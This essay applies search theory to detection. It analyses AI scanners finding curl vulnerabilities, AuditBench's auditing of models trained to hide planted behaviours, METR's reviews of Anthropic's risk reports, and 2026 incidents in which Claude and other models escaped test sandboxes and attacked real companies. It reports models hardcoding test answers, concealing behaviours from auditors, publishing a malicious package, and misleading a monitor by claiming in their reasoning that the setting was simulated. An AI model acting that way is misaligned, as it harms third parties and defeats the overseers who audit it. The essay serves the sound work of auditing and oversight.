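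Stenberg then asked AISLE for a full audit. In its post about the audit, AISLE reported 24 vulnerabilities, 18 of which appeared in the 14 October release. The other six are almost certainly the ones from September, because AISLE puts its total at 17 before the October release and 35 after it. The October release also happened to contain 24 vulnerabilities, counting those from other researchers.

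| curl release | Vulnerabilities published | Reported by AISLE | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 September | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 October | 24 | 18 | 6 |

Without AISLE, the counts would have been 12, 4 and 6, and curl would have appeared to have few vulnerabilities left. The July closure probably explains part of the September dip.

October's release also fixed a much more serious flaw. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg explained that the project had brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it, and that it had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The new one was another use-after-free error, this time in HTTP/2 uploads (Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*). An attacker could use it to run code on the victim's machine, though only, as Stenberg wrote in his letter of 16 October, after a long series of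 unlucky coincidences. The September release had accepted no new features since 8 August, so the flaw was very probably already in the code when the two lists were empty.

The team kept receiving reports and had confirmed five further vulnerabilities by 16 October. By 24 October, the date of the letter, it had confirmed thirteen and was receiving about ten reports a day.

### Forty-five claims from Anthropic's scanner

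At the end of October, curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. On 5 November it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining claim was wrong, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

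| Scan | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Anthropic's 45 reports came ten weeks after one of its models had apparently run out of vulnerabilities to report, and 41 of them described real problems. Stenberg does not think the company officially says which model the service uses or how often it rescans. curl had also raised its standard for classifying a reported problem as a low-severity vulnerability. At the 21% confirmation rate of AISLE's August reports, the November batch would have contained about nine vulnerabilities instead of five. The stricter standard may explain some of the difference, or the reports may have been about smaller problems.

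### What the empty lists had shown

By August, curl had fixed the flaws that Mythos and Codex Security had found earlier, so another scan by either one could report only what it had previously missed. An empty list showed that these scanners could find nothing more with the effort then spent, but it was little evidence about whether curl still had flaws that they rarely or never catch.

AISLE's 24 finds give a rough idea of how little. Suppose that all 24 flaws were in the code on 24 August and that the Mythos scan had the same independent chance of catching each one. At 12%, it would have missed all 24 less than 5% of the time, so its sensitivity to these flaws was probably below 12%. With only the six finds from September, the limit would be about 40%. Both limits are too low if the misses had a common cause, such as a filter that removed everything minor, because 24 misses might then be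 little more evidence than one.

Several things could explain why AISLE found flaws that the other scanners did not report. For the September finds, the record rules out only one explanation, that the flaws were in new code. According to curl, the newest of the six flaws had been there since version 8.14.0, released in May 2025, and the oldest since version 7.45.0, released in October 2015.

Different reporting thresholds are harder to rule out. The same curl team judged everyone's reports, but each scanner has its own threshold for what to report. Stenberg guessed that Mythos had a high one, because hardly any of the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in its May report were false positives. The model may have detected some of the six flaws in August and dropped them as too minor or too uncertain. An operator could check this by keeping the candidates that a scanner rejects and comparing them with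 later finds.

AISLE may also have searched harder. Stenberg (2026) writes in *A curl audit by Aisle* that several AISLE engineers had spent a lot of time and energy on curl over the previous year. A fair comparison would need each scanner's cost and number of runs. Fort does not give these figures for AISLE, and Stenberg's August remarks about Mythos and Codex Security, as Fort quotes them, do not include them either.

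Finally, AISLE says it made important improvements to its detector in late summer. It had been scanning curl since 2025, and all six flaws had been in released versions since May of that year or earlier, so its own previous scans had missed them too. The August result therefore compares AISLE's new search with its old ones as much as it compares AISLE with Mythos. The public record doesn't show whether AISLE found the flaws because its detector had improved or because it had searched for longer.

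### Whether new finds are getting younger

Stenberg had already proposed a test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) for how close a project is to having no bugs. If tools can find almost every flaw, they will soon clear out the old ones, leaving only those that developers have just introduced. The age of newly reported vulnerabilities should then fall towards zero. The number of bugs to fix should also fall, however loosely the project defines a bug.

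On 30 April, Stenberg plotted the number of bug fixes in curl and the average and median age of all its vulnerabilities when they were reported. Neither the ages nor the number of fixes had begun to fall, so he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He also warned that data from a single project are very weak evidence.

The September release supports the same conclusion. It fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl itself. The median one dated from version 7.71.0, released about six years earlier in June 2020, and the youngest was about 15 months old. According to the curl project, at least one flaw published in October was already present in version 8.8.0, released in May 2024. The release notes in *25 years on Apple computers* (2026) also record 302 bug fixes in the 70 days before the September release. That is 4.3 a day, more than three times the project's all-time average of 1.3.

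The test is better at refuting a claim that few flaws remain than at supporting one. Finding old flaws proves that earlier searches missed some. But if all the newly found flaws were recent, the tools might be checking only recent changes, or they might all miss the same kind of old flaw, and flaws that nobody finds don't affect the average age.

The average age of the flaws found can also rise while a project is improving. Suppose a project finds eight new flaws and two old ones in a year, and then starts using AI reviewers that catch every new flaw before release. The next year it finds only two old ones. The number of finds has fallen by 80%, but their average age has risen. curl uses AI tools to review proposed changes, which may be one reason the September release contained no flaws less than a year old. A better detector can also raise the average age by exposing flaws that have been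 there for decades.

Stenberg's graph also averages over every vulnerability ever reported, so it changes slowly. curl had published 188 by May. If their average age was seven years, adding 18 brand-new flaws would have lowered the average only to 6.4. An average for each release would show a change much sooner.

The number of fixes depends partly on what people consider worth fixing. Stenberg notes that AI scanners tend to report theoretical problems that no user has ever run into. If there are very many such problems, the fix rate could stay high long after the serious flaws are gone. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk on 6 October, he said that new findings tended to be less serious and that the wave would probably slow down eventually. The high-severity HTTP/2 flaw he announced the next day was an exception to the trend toward less serious findings.

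A more useful version of the test would count only flaws more than, say, two years old and report how many each detector finds per scan. If several dissimilar detectors all found fewer and fewer old flaws for the same effort, that would be good evidence that the old flaws were running out.

### Different detectors on the same code

The scans of curl differed in model, method, effort and date all at once. Two experiments from 2026 hold more of these fixed.

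Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. Each searched the same version of a production program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. A pattern matcher picked out about 150 files for an agent to investigate. The same model then rechecked the findings in a new session and discarded those it no longer judged valid. The researchers grouped reports of the same flaw and put the findings through a separate review, with a working demonstration where possible.

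Together, the scans found 265 confirmed security flaws, counted by root cause. The most productive model found 160 of them (60.4%) in two runs and missed the other 105. Thirty-eight flaws appeared in only one model's results. All the models scanned the same code, and their findings went through the same final review, so neither explains these differences. Some of the differences may arise because each model applied its own threshold for discarding findings. The 265 also excludes any flaw that every model missed, so the most productive model's true recall was probably below 60%.

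Running the best model again would not have revealed how many flaws it was missing. Depending on the model, an average run found 68% to 91% of what two runs found together. At those rates, applying the capture-recapture formula to the best model's two runs would give an estimate of about 162 to 206 flaws, when at least 265 existed.

Changing the method can matter even when the model stays the same. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt et al., 2026) combines an AI agent with CrossHair, a tool that runs Python code on symbols instead of particular values. CrossHair calls a function with an unknown x, where an ordinary test might use the number 5, and records what must be true of x for the program to follow each path. A solver then looks for a value of x that breaks a stated rule, such as "a customer's balance is never negative".

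CrossHair needs someone to write those rules and imitate any database the program uses. In this system, the agent does both. A separate agent then judges each violation, because a badly written rule or an unrealistic imitation of the database can cause a false alarm. The system reports a bug only if a test reproduces it in the unmodified program.

The researchers ran the system on 11 web applications with about 1.16 million lines of code and compared it with the same model simply reading the code and looking for bugs:

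| | Bugs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1,050 |
| of which CrossHair found | 221 |
| of which the agent noticed while writing rules | 829 |
| Same model reading the code | 1,824 |

Reading the code was much more productive, but it missed 312 of the system's bugs, including a third of the 221 that CrossHair found. CrossHair mostly found crashes caused by unusual inputs, such as empty strings, missing fields and odd characters, while reading mostly found code that ran but gave the wrong answer. With either method, each bug counted only if a test reproduced it, so a looser standard of proof does not explain the difference.

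The two methods also differ in what a clean result can mean. CrossHair tried every path it could distinguish in 3.6% of the functions and found no violation. Granberry and colleagues call such an exhausted search strong evidence, though not proof, that the function obeys its rule. Even then, the rule may be too weak to catch a bug. A model that reads a function and reports nothing gives no comparable sign that it has checked every case.

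Given these experiments, the August episode at curl looks fairly ordinary. When one detector stops finding flaws, a sufficiently different one will often find more, even if the first is better overall.

### When to reopen a closed search

A sound decision to stop scanning with one detector does not cover another with different blind spots. The search is worth reopening if

flaws thought to remain × new detector's chance of catching each × loss avoided per flaw > cost of scanning and checking

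Suppose an auditor believes that 30 flaws remain after the old detector reports nothing more. If another run of that detector has a 1% chance of catching each one, it should find 0.3 of a flaw on average. A new detector with a 20% chance should find six. The number of remaining flaws is the same in both cases, so whether to keep searching depends on how well the new detector catches what the old one missed. Its average score on a public benchmark may be a poor measure of that.

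Flaws that earlier scanners missed provide a better test. Before scanning the current version of curl, an operator could run a new detector on version 8.21.0, the last to contain the six flaws that AISLE reported in August. A detector that finds several of them probably misses different flaws than the August scanners did. However, the model's training data may include descriptions of published flaws, so flaws that are not yet public make a fairer test.

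The operator could also try the new detector on a random tenth of the code. If the 24 flaws from AISLE's audit were scattered independently through curl, a random tenth would have had a 92% chance of containing at least one. Flaws tend to cluster, so the true chance was lower, but the trial would still have had a good chance of showing that the search was worth reopening. Finding nothing in the trial would be weaker evidence than finding a flaw.

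A new version or a longer prompt may not make a detector different enough to find more flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models better instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another. Their measure of flaws found, weighted by severity, rose by 86% for the smallest model but only 2% for the strongest, and that 2% was within the normal variation between runs. Granberry and colleagues kept the same model but changed the method, and found hundreds of additional bugs.

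The cost of checking reports can still rule out a new search. Stenberg said in his October talk that each report takes hours to days to assess. At a modest four hours per report and $100 an hour, checking AISLE's 29 August reports would have cost about $1,900 for each confirmed vulnerability, and checking the 45 from OSS Scanner about $3,600, though the reports also revealed many ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the service kept sending findings this trivial. Withdrawing for that reason could be sound even if more vulnerabilities were certain to be found.

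An operator should not base that decision on the typical find alone, because rare serious flaws can account for most of the benefit. curl published 52 vulnerabilities in its June, September and October releases, and only one was high severity. If that one would have done 100 times as much harm as each of the others, fixing it accounted for about two-thirds of the harm prevented.

A single old flaw disproves an earlier claim that no flaws of that kind remained in the code. The auditor should also lower the sensitivity it assumed for the detector that missed the flaw, and recheck other projects that were closed based on that detector's results. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel's stable releases, replied to Stenberg's August post that he was seeing the same pattern from AISLE in the kernel.

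A completeness claim should therefore also name the detector, its version and the date. On 24 August, curl's maintainers could truthfully have said that Mythos and Codex Security reported no further vulnerabilities in the current code. AISLE's reports were consistent with that statement, but they would have disproved a claim that curl had no vulnerabilities left.

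## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers who audit language models can measure an auditor's sensitivity by planting the behaviour it has to find. They train a model to behave in some undesirable way, give the model to an auditor who does not know what the behaviour is, and check whether the auditor can name it. Many such trials together show what share of planted behaviours the auditor finds. Nobody can calculate that share for a scanner run on curl, because the number of vulnerabilities curl still has is unknown.

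### Where to look in a model

A model has several kinds of places to search, and nobody has a complete list of the places of any kind, whereas a code auditor can at least list the files.

The most obvious things for an auditor to search are prompts. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens. A behaviour may appear only late in a long conversation or only with a certain sort of user. An auditor can also search the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Interpretability tools match some patterns in these numbers, called features, to concepts such as government regulation, but they leave much of the network unexplained.

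The formula for a random search needs the size of the area to be searched, and prompts have no useful equivalent. Nearly all strings of ten tokens are gibberish, so the share an auditor has tried is meaningless. An auditor can instead spread its prior over kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or political bias, and reserve some for kinds it has not thought of. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and 30% of that chance belongs to kinds the search cannot detect. Even if the search never misses any other kind, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%.

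### Fifty-six models with something to find

Human teams played the first of these auditing games. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. However, a team cannot play the same game again once it knows the answer. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave that model to AI agents. An agent can start each game with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like.

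In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with hidden behaviours, because a single model with one hidden objective is a narrow test. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours to plant. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in many answers, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentions a particular law.

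The researchers taught each behaviour to half of the models through example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and to the other half through 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly done so. They then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using a more effective method on half of them, so each behaviour exists in four versions. Every model still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

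The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its instructions were to identify the planted behaviour, which revealed that one existed. It could talk to the target and write the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

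### What the tools added

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with conversation alone. The most successful tools changed how the target produced text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply and the target continues. In user sampling, the target writes what the user might say next. In text completion, the target continues plain text that is not part of a conversation. These techniques helped a great deal when a second model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results, but they did not help when the agent had to operate them itself.

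| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that work on the target's internals did less well. They included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features; activation oracles, models trained to describe activations in words; and steering, which alters activations to change how the target answers. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

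How a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2% with the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate on the hardest group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

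Automated text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. It probably did well on the document-trained models because it makes a model produce the kind of text it was trained on. Someone auditing an ordinary model does not know which group any hidden behaviour would resemble.

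### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

One model's planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for hardcoded answers, and they missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool produces the right evidence but doesn't improve the agent's results.

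In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain version of text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed.

Other tools led agents to neglect work they would have done well alone. Sheshadri and colleagues had Petri, another auditing agent, talk with each target beforehand, and let the investigating agent read summaries of 50 of these conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents working alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents working alone almost never raised. With Petri, the agent identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when working alone, but it identified a concern for animal welfare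 in only 37, compared with 60. Steering a target towards honesty hurt the audits more, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in and the agent followed these false leads.

A tool's score in a separate test can therefore greatly overstate what it adds to an audit.

### From a success rate to a residual probability

The success rate can serve as the sensitivity in Bayes' rule for a clean scan, but an AuditBench agent never returns a clean scan. It submits ten guesses even if it has found nothing. In a real audit somebody would have to test those guesses, and the audit would be clean if none of them held up. Suppose that this checking makes no mistakes, that the prior probability of a hidden behaviour is 10%, and that the agent uses automated text completion. After a clean audit:

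residual probability = 0.10 × (1 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.58) = 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5%

The answer depends heavily on which AuditBench figure the auditor borrows:

| Success rate used as the sensitivity | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 87%: text completion, easiest group | 1.5% | 12% |
| 58%: text completion, all models | 4.5% | 30% |
| 31%: text completion, models that learned from conversations | 7.1% | 41% |
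| 22%: average of all tools, hardest group | 8.0% | 44% |

The checker will also make mistakes. If it recognises only 80% of correct guesses, sensitivity falls from 58% to 46% and the residual probability in the example rises from 4.5% to 5.6%. Wrong confirmations are harder to allow for because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an audit would report one in a model that has none.

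The 896 investigations behind each rate cover only 14 behaviours. If success rates varied between behaviours as widely as in the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, an average over 14 of them would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, however many times the researchers ran the agent. The true rate behind the 58% could then be anywhere from 39% to 77%, and the residual probability would fall from 6.3% to 2.5% across that range.

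### Pooling investigations

An operator can also run many investigations of the same model and check every guess they produce. This helps most with behaviours that the agent finds only occasionally. On one document-trained model, the agent working alone identified the scepticism about AI regulation in one run out of 16. If that is the true rate and the runs are independent, 16 pooled runs have a 64% chance of including a success, and reaching 95% takes 47 runs. Those 47 runs would produce 470 guesses to check, though many would be duplicates. One success in 16 is also weak evidence about the rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or as high as 30%.

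With activation oracles, the agent identified the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. Without them, it would have needed about 32 pooled runs to have the same chance of success as a single run with them.

Some behaviours are hard to find without a particular tool. One pair of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this without tools, and none of the internal tools helped. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other when it used automated user sampling, which has the target write the user's side of a conversation. The target produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated people from different AI companies.

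Correlated misses are also a problem for pooling. Suppose a hidden behaviour is equally likely to be a type that text completion finds 85% of the time or a type it finds 31% of the time. An operator who used the average of 58% and treated five clean investigations as independent would lower a 10% prior to 0.15%. Working out the two cases separately gives 0.9%, about six times as high. Even 0.9% is too low, because success rates also vary within each type.

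### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The calculation applies to an ordinary model only if auditors find natural behaviours about as often as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to expect auditors to find planted ones more often. Teaching a model one behaviour with brief extra training changes a small and readable part of its internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerged over all of training may be more diffuse. Auditors can also check a guess about a planted behaviour against a short description, while a natural behaviour may be a mixture of tendencies that nobody has named.

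Audits might also catch natural behaviours more often than planted ones. The researchers trained their models not to admit what they do, whereas a natural side effect of training may lack that protection and show up in ordinary use. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and it had a small budget. If a better-equipped auditor caught 80% of natural behaviours, a clean audit would lower a 10% prior to 2.2%. If an auditor caught only 29% of them, half the rate for the planted behaviours, a clean audit would lower the prior only to 7.3%.

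The auditor may also know in advance which behaviours could have been planted. An agent that had seen the list of 14 behaviours could submit ten of them without examining the target and be right 71% of the time, well above the best tool's 58%. Haiku 4.5 worked without the list, but the researchers have published it, so later models may have read it in training. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. Success on those six is weaker evidence of how well the tools would work on a new behaviour.

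Planting leaves out whatever the people doing it did not think of, as it did with the five defects in the imitation of the AEGIS files. It can also penalise an agent for a real discovery, because Llama has undesirable tendencies of its own that the researchers did not remove, and an agent that uses its guesses on those gets no credit.

Researchers can check whether audit results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones by taking natural behaviours known from other sources and seeing whether earlier audits had found them.

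### METR's verdict on Anthropic's search

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considered evidence of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well the alignment assessment, a set of tests, could detect misaligned behaviour. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviours, so METR suspected that similar ones remained undetected. It also thought that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, might have weakened the results. METR still agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

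In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from its models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

The new estimate appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. The first three rest on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and the particular training these models received. In search theory, such arguments set the prior probability. Only the fourth rests on the alignment assessment, which corresponds to the search.

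Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was nowhere near sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

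One can accept the risk estimate and still doubt that the search found everything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has serious misalignment that the audits missed, and a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.2%. If a more capable successor had a 20% chance of being able to cause one, the risk would rise to 4%, even with equally good audits. A verdict that relies on a model's limited capabilities therefore has to be reassessed for each more capable model.

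Another set of invented numbers can also illustrate the doubt about detecting a higher risk. Suppose Anthropic's methods would lead to a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should lower that only to 16% after a verdict of "low".

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. For the March review, METR had also used its own measurements of the model's capabilities. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

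Readers could better judge an auditing agent's search for themselves if its success rate at finding behaviours planted in copies of the same model were published, along with the effort spent. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader case for publishing such evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, thinks companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside scientists to see enough evidence to form their own views. Cotra also warns that good results on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them.

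### When the target is placed against the searcher

If training removes the behaviours that a test catches and leaves the rest, the remaining behaviours will be where that test is weak. The same happens if an opponent who knows the search plan chooses where to hide a behaviour. Koopman's and Blackwell's rules do not cover these cases.

Search games cover audits of models with planted hidden behaviours. One player places a target, another looks for it, and whatever one gains the other loses. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs introduced these games in his 1965 book *Differential Games*, and Shmuel Gal and Steve Alpern later developed the theory.

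Suppose a searcher can look in only one of two places. A look has a sensitivity of 0.9 in the first place and 0.3 in the second. If the target is equally likely to be in either, the searcher should look in the first, for a 0.45 chance of detection. But an opponent who expects this will put the target in the second place, reducing the chance to zero.

The searcher can do better by choosing at random. If q is the probability of looking in the first place, the chance of detection is 0.9q when the target is there and 0.3(1 − q) when it is in the second. The opponent will pick whichever is lower, so the searcher should make them equal:

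0.9q = 0.3(1 − q), so q = 0.25 and the chance of detection is 0.225

Three times out of four, the searcher looks in the place where its search is weaker, because otherwise the opponent would have good reason to hide the target there. Knowing these odds doesn't help the opponent, as long as the searcher's actual choice stays secret. This strategy guarantees the searcher a 0.225 chance of finding the target, half the 0.45 it would have if the target were equally likely to be in either place.

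If looks miss independently, a second look raises the guaranteed chance of detection to 41%. The best plan is to look once in each place 46% of the time, and otherwise to look twice in the place where a look is less likely to find the target. If the target is equally likely to be in either place, the best plan for that case has a 60% chance of finding it.

If the searcher can look only once, the guaranteed chance of detection is 1 divided by the sum of 1/d over all the places, where d is the detector's sensitivity in each place. Adding a third place with a sensitivity of 0.05 cuts this chance from 22.5% to 4%. Adding a place where the detector has zero sensitivity, or one that the searcher has left off the list, cuts it to zero. Nobody has a complete list of the places in a model, so an auditor can calculate a guaranteed chance only for the prompts, situations and features on its own list,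 not for the whole model.

Planning for an opponent lowers the chance of finding the target if there is no opponent. In the example with one look and two places, suppose the chance is w that an opponent who knows the plan has placed the target, and that otherwise the target is equally likely to be in either place. Always looking in the first place then succeeds with probability 0.45(1 − w), while the random plan succeeds with probability 0.225 whether or not there is an opponent. The random plan is better only if w is above one half. For a side effect of training that no test has shaped, it is better to plan the search from an ordinary prior.

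Most of AuditBench's models fall between these cases. The researchers trained the models to resist questioning that had drawn out confessions, but they did not choose the behaviours to defeat a particular auditor. Tools that worked on models with the weaker version of this training often failed on those with the stronger version.

Planted targets can also give a misleading estimate of sensitivity if an opponent hides the real target where the searcher is unlikely to find it. If a test spread its planted targets evenly over the two places, an auditor who always looked in the first would find 45% of them, but an opponent who knew this could reduce the detection rate to zero by hiding the real target in the second. An auditor who used the random plan would find only 22.5% of the planted targets, but no opponent could reduce that rate.

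## Searching logs for incidents that were missed

A pre-release audit can miss behaviour that later shows up in a model's logs. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic's audits had given no warning of misalignment that serious. Neither Anthropic nor the first two victims it reached noticed the break-ins as they happened. Anthropic found the break-ins later by searching transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run.

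### How three incidents became four

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the day after it began looking, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs.

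All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

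In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review used AI agents to search for incidents because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly. That search missed the whole set. The mistake was apparently in choosing which runs to examine, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident.

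Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagent logs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

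### What the larger search can support

That statement specifies a scope and a kind of target, but Anthropic doesn't give the sensitivity of either stage in its description of the search. An incident is counted only if it gets through both stages, so if the first scan caught 95% of incidents and Claude recognised 80% of those it read, the overall sensitivity would be 76%. The first scan was probably the more sensitive stage, because an agent normally has to use a system's address to attack it over the internet.

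Finding the four known incidents again is a small test of the search. If the search caught each incident independently with a probability of 47%, it would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Finding all four is compatible with missing about half of all incidents. This calculation also assumes the four are typical. Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search, and they all came from exercises built by the same outside company, so an undiscovered incident might look different.

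Anthropic's tests of one of its monitors, a different detector from the one used in the search, show how a model reading transcripts can miss an attack. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, and would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but if Claude also read the models' reasoning, it may have missed other attacks in which the reasoning contained similar claims.

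The claim also depends on what Anthropic counts as severe, and its view of the same transcripts changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its statement also doesn't specify how many milder cases the search found.

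METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI for METR's earlier report on the Hugging Face case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR had also begun searching its own records. In August, METR (2026) wrote that after an initial scan it currently had "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised a fuller update. This leaves open whether such a hack took place. METR did not report the sensitivity of its scan either.

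### A case that network traffic revealed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate case without searching transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. *Incident Report*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and, to the best of AISI's knowledge, did no real harm.

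This case is not one of Anthropic's four. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off to see what they can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes AISI's deliberate internet connection from the accidental one in Anthropic's own tests.

Monitoring network traffic is a useful second way to detect incidents because it is unlikely to miss the same ones as a model reading transcripts. If an agent writes that it believes it is in a simulation, that can mislead the model, but it does not change how much data leaves the network.

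### Reading a sample of what the search set aside

Anthropic's first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed. Lawyers have a similar problem on a smaller scale when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions and uses software to pick out the likely ones. To check the software, reviewers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents it set aside and look for relevant ones it missed.

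Suppose a share q of the documents set aside are relevant, and the reviewers read n of them. The chance that none of the n is relevant is (1 − q)^n. This chance shrinks as q grows, and it reaches 5% when

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so q is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If n randomly chosen documents contain nothing relevant, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of the whole pile is relevant.

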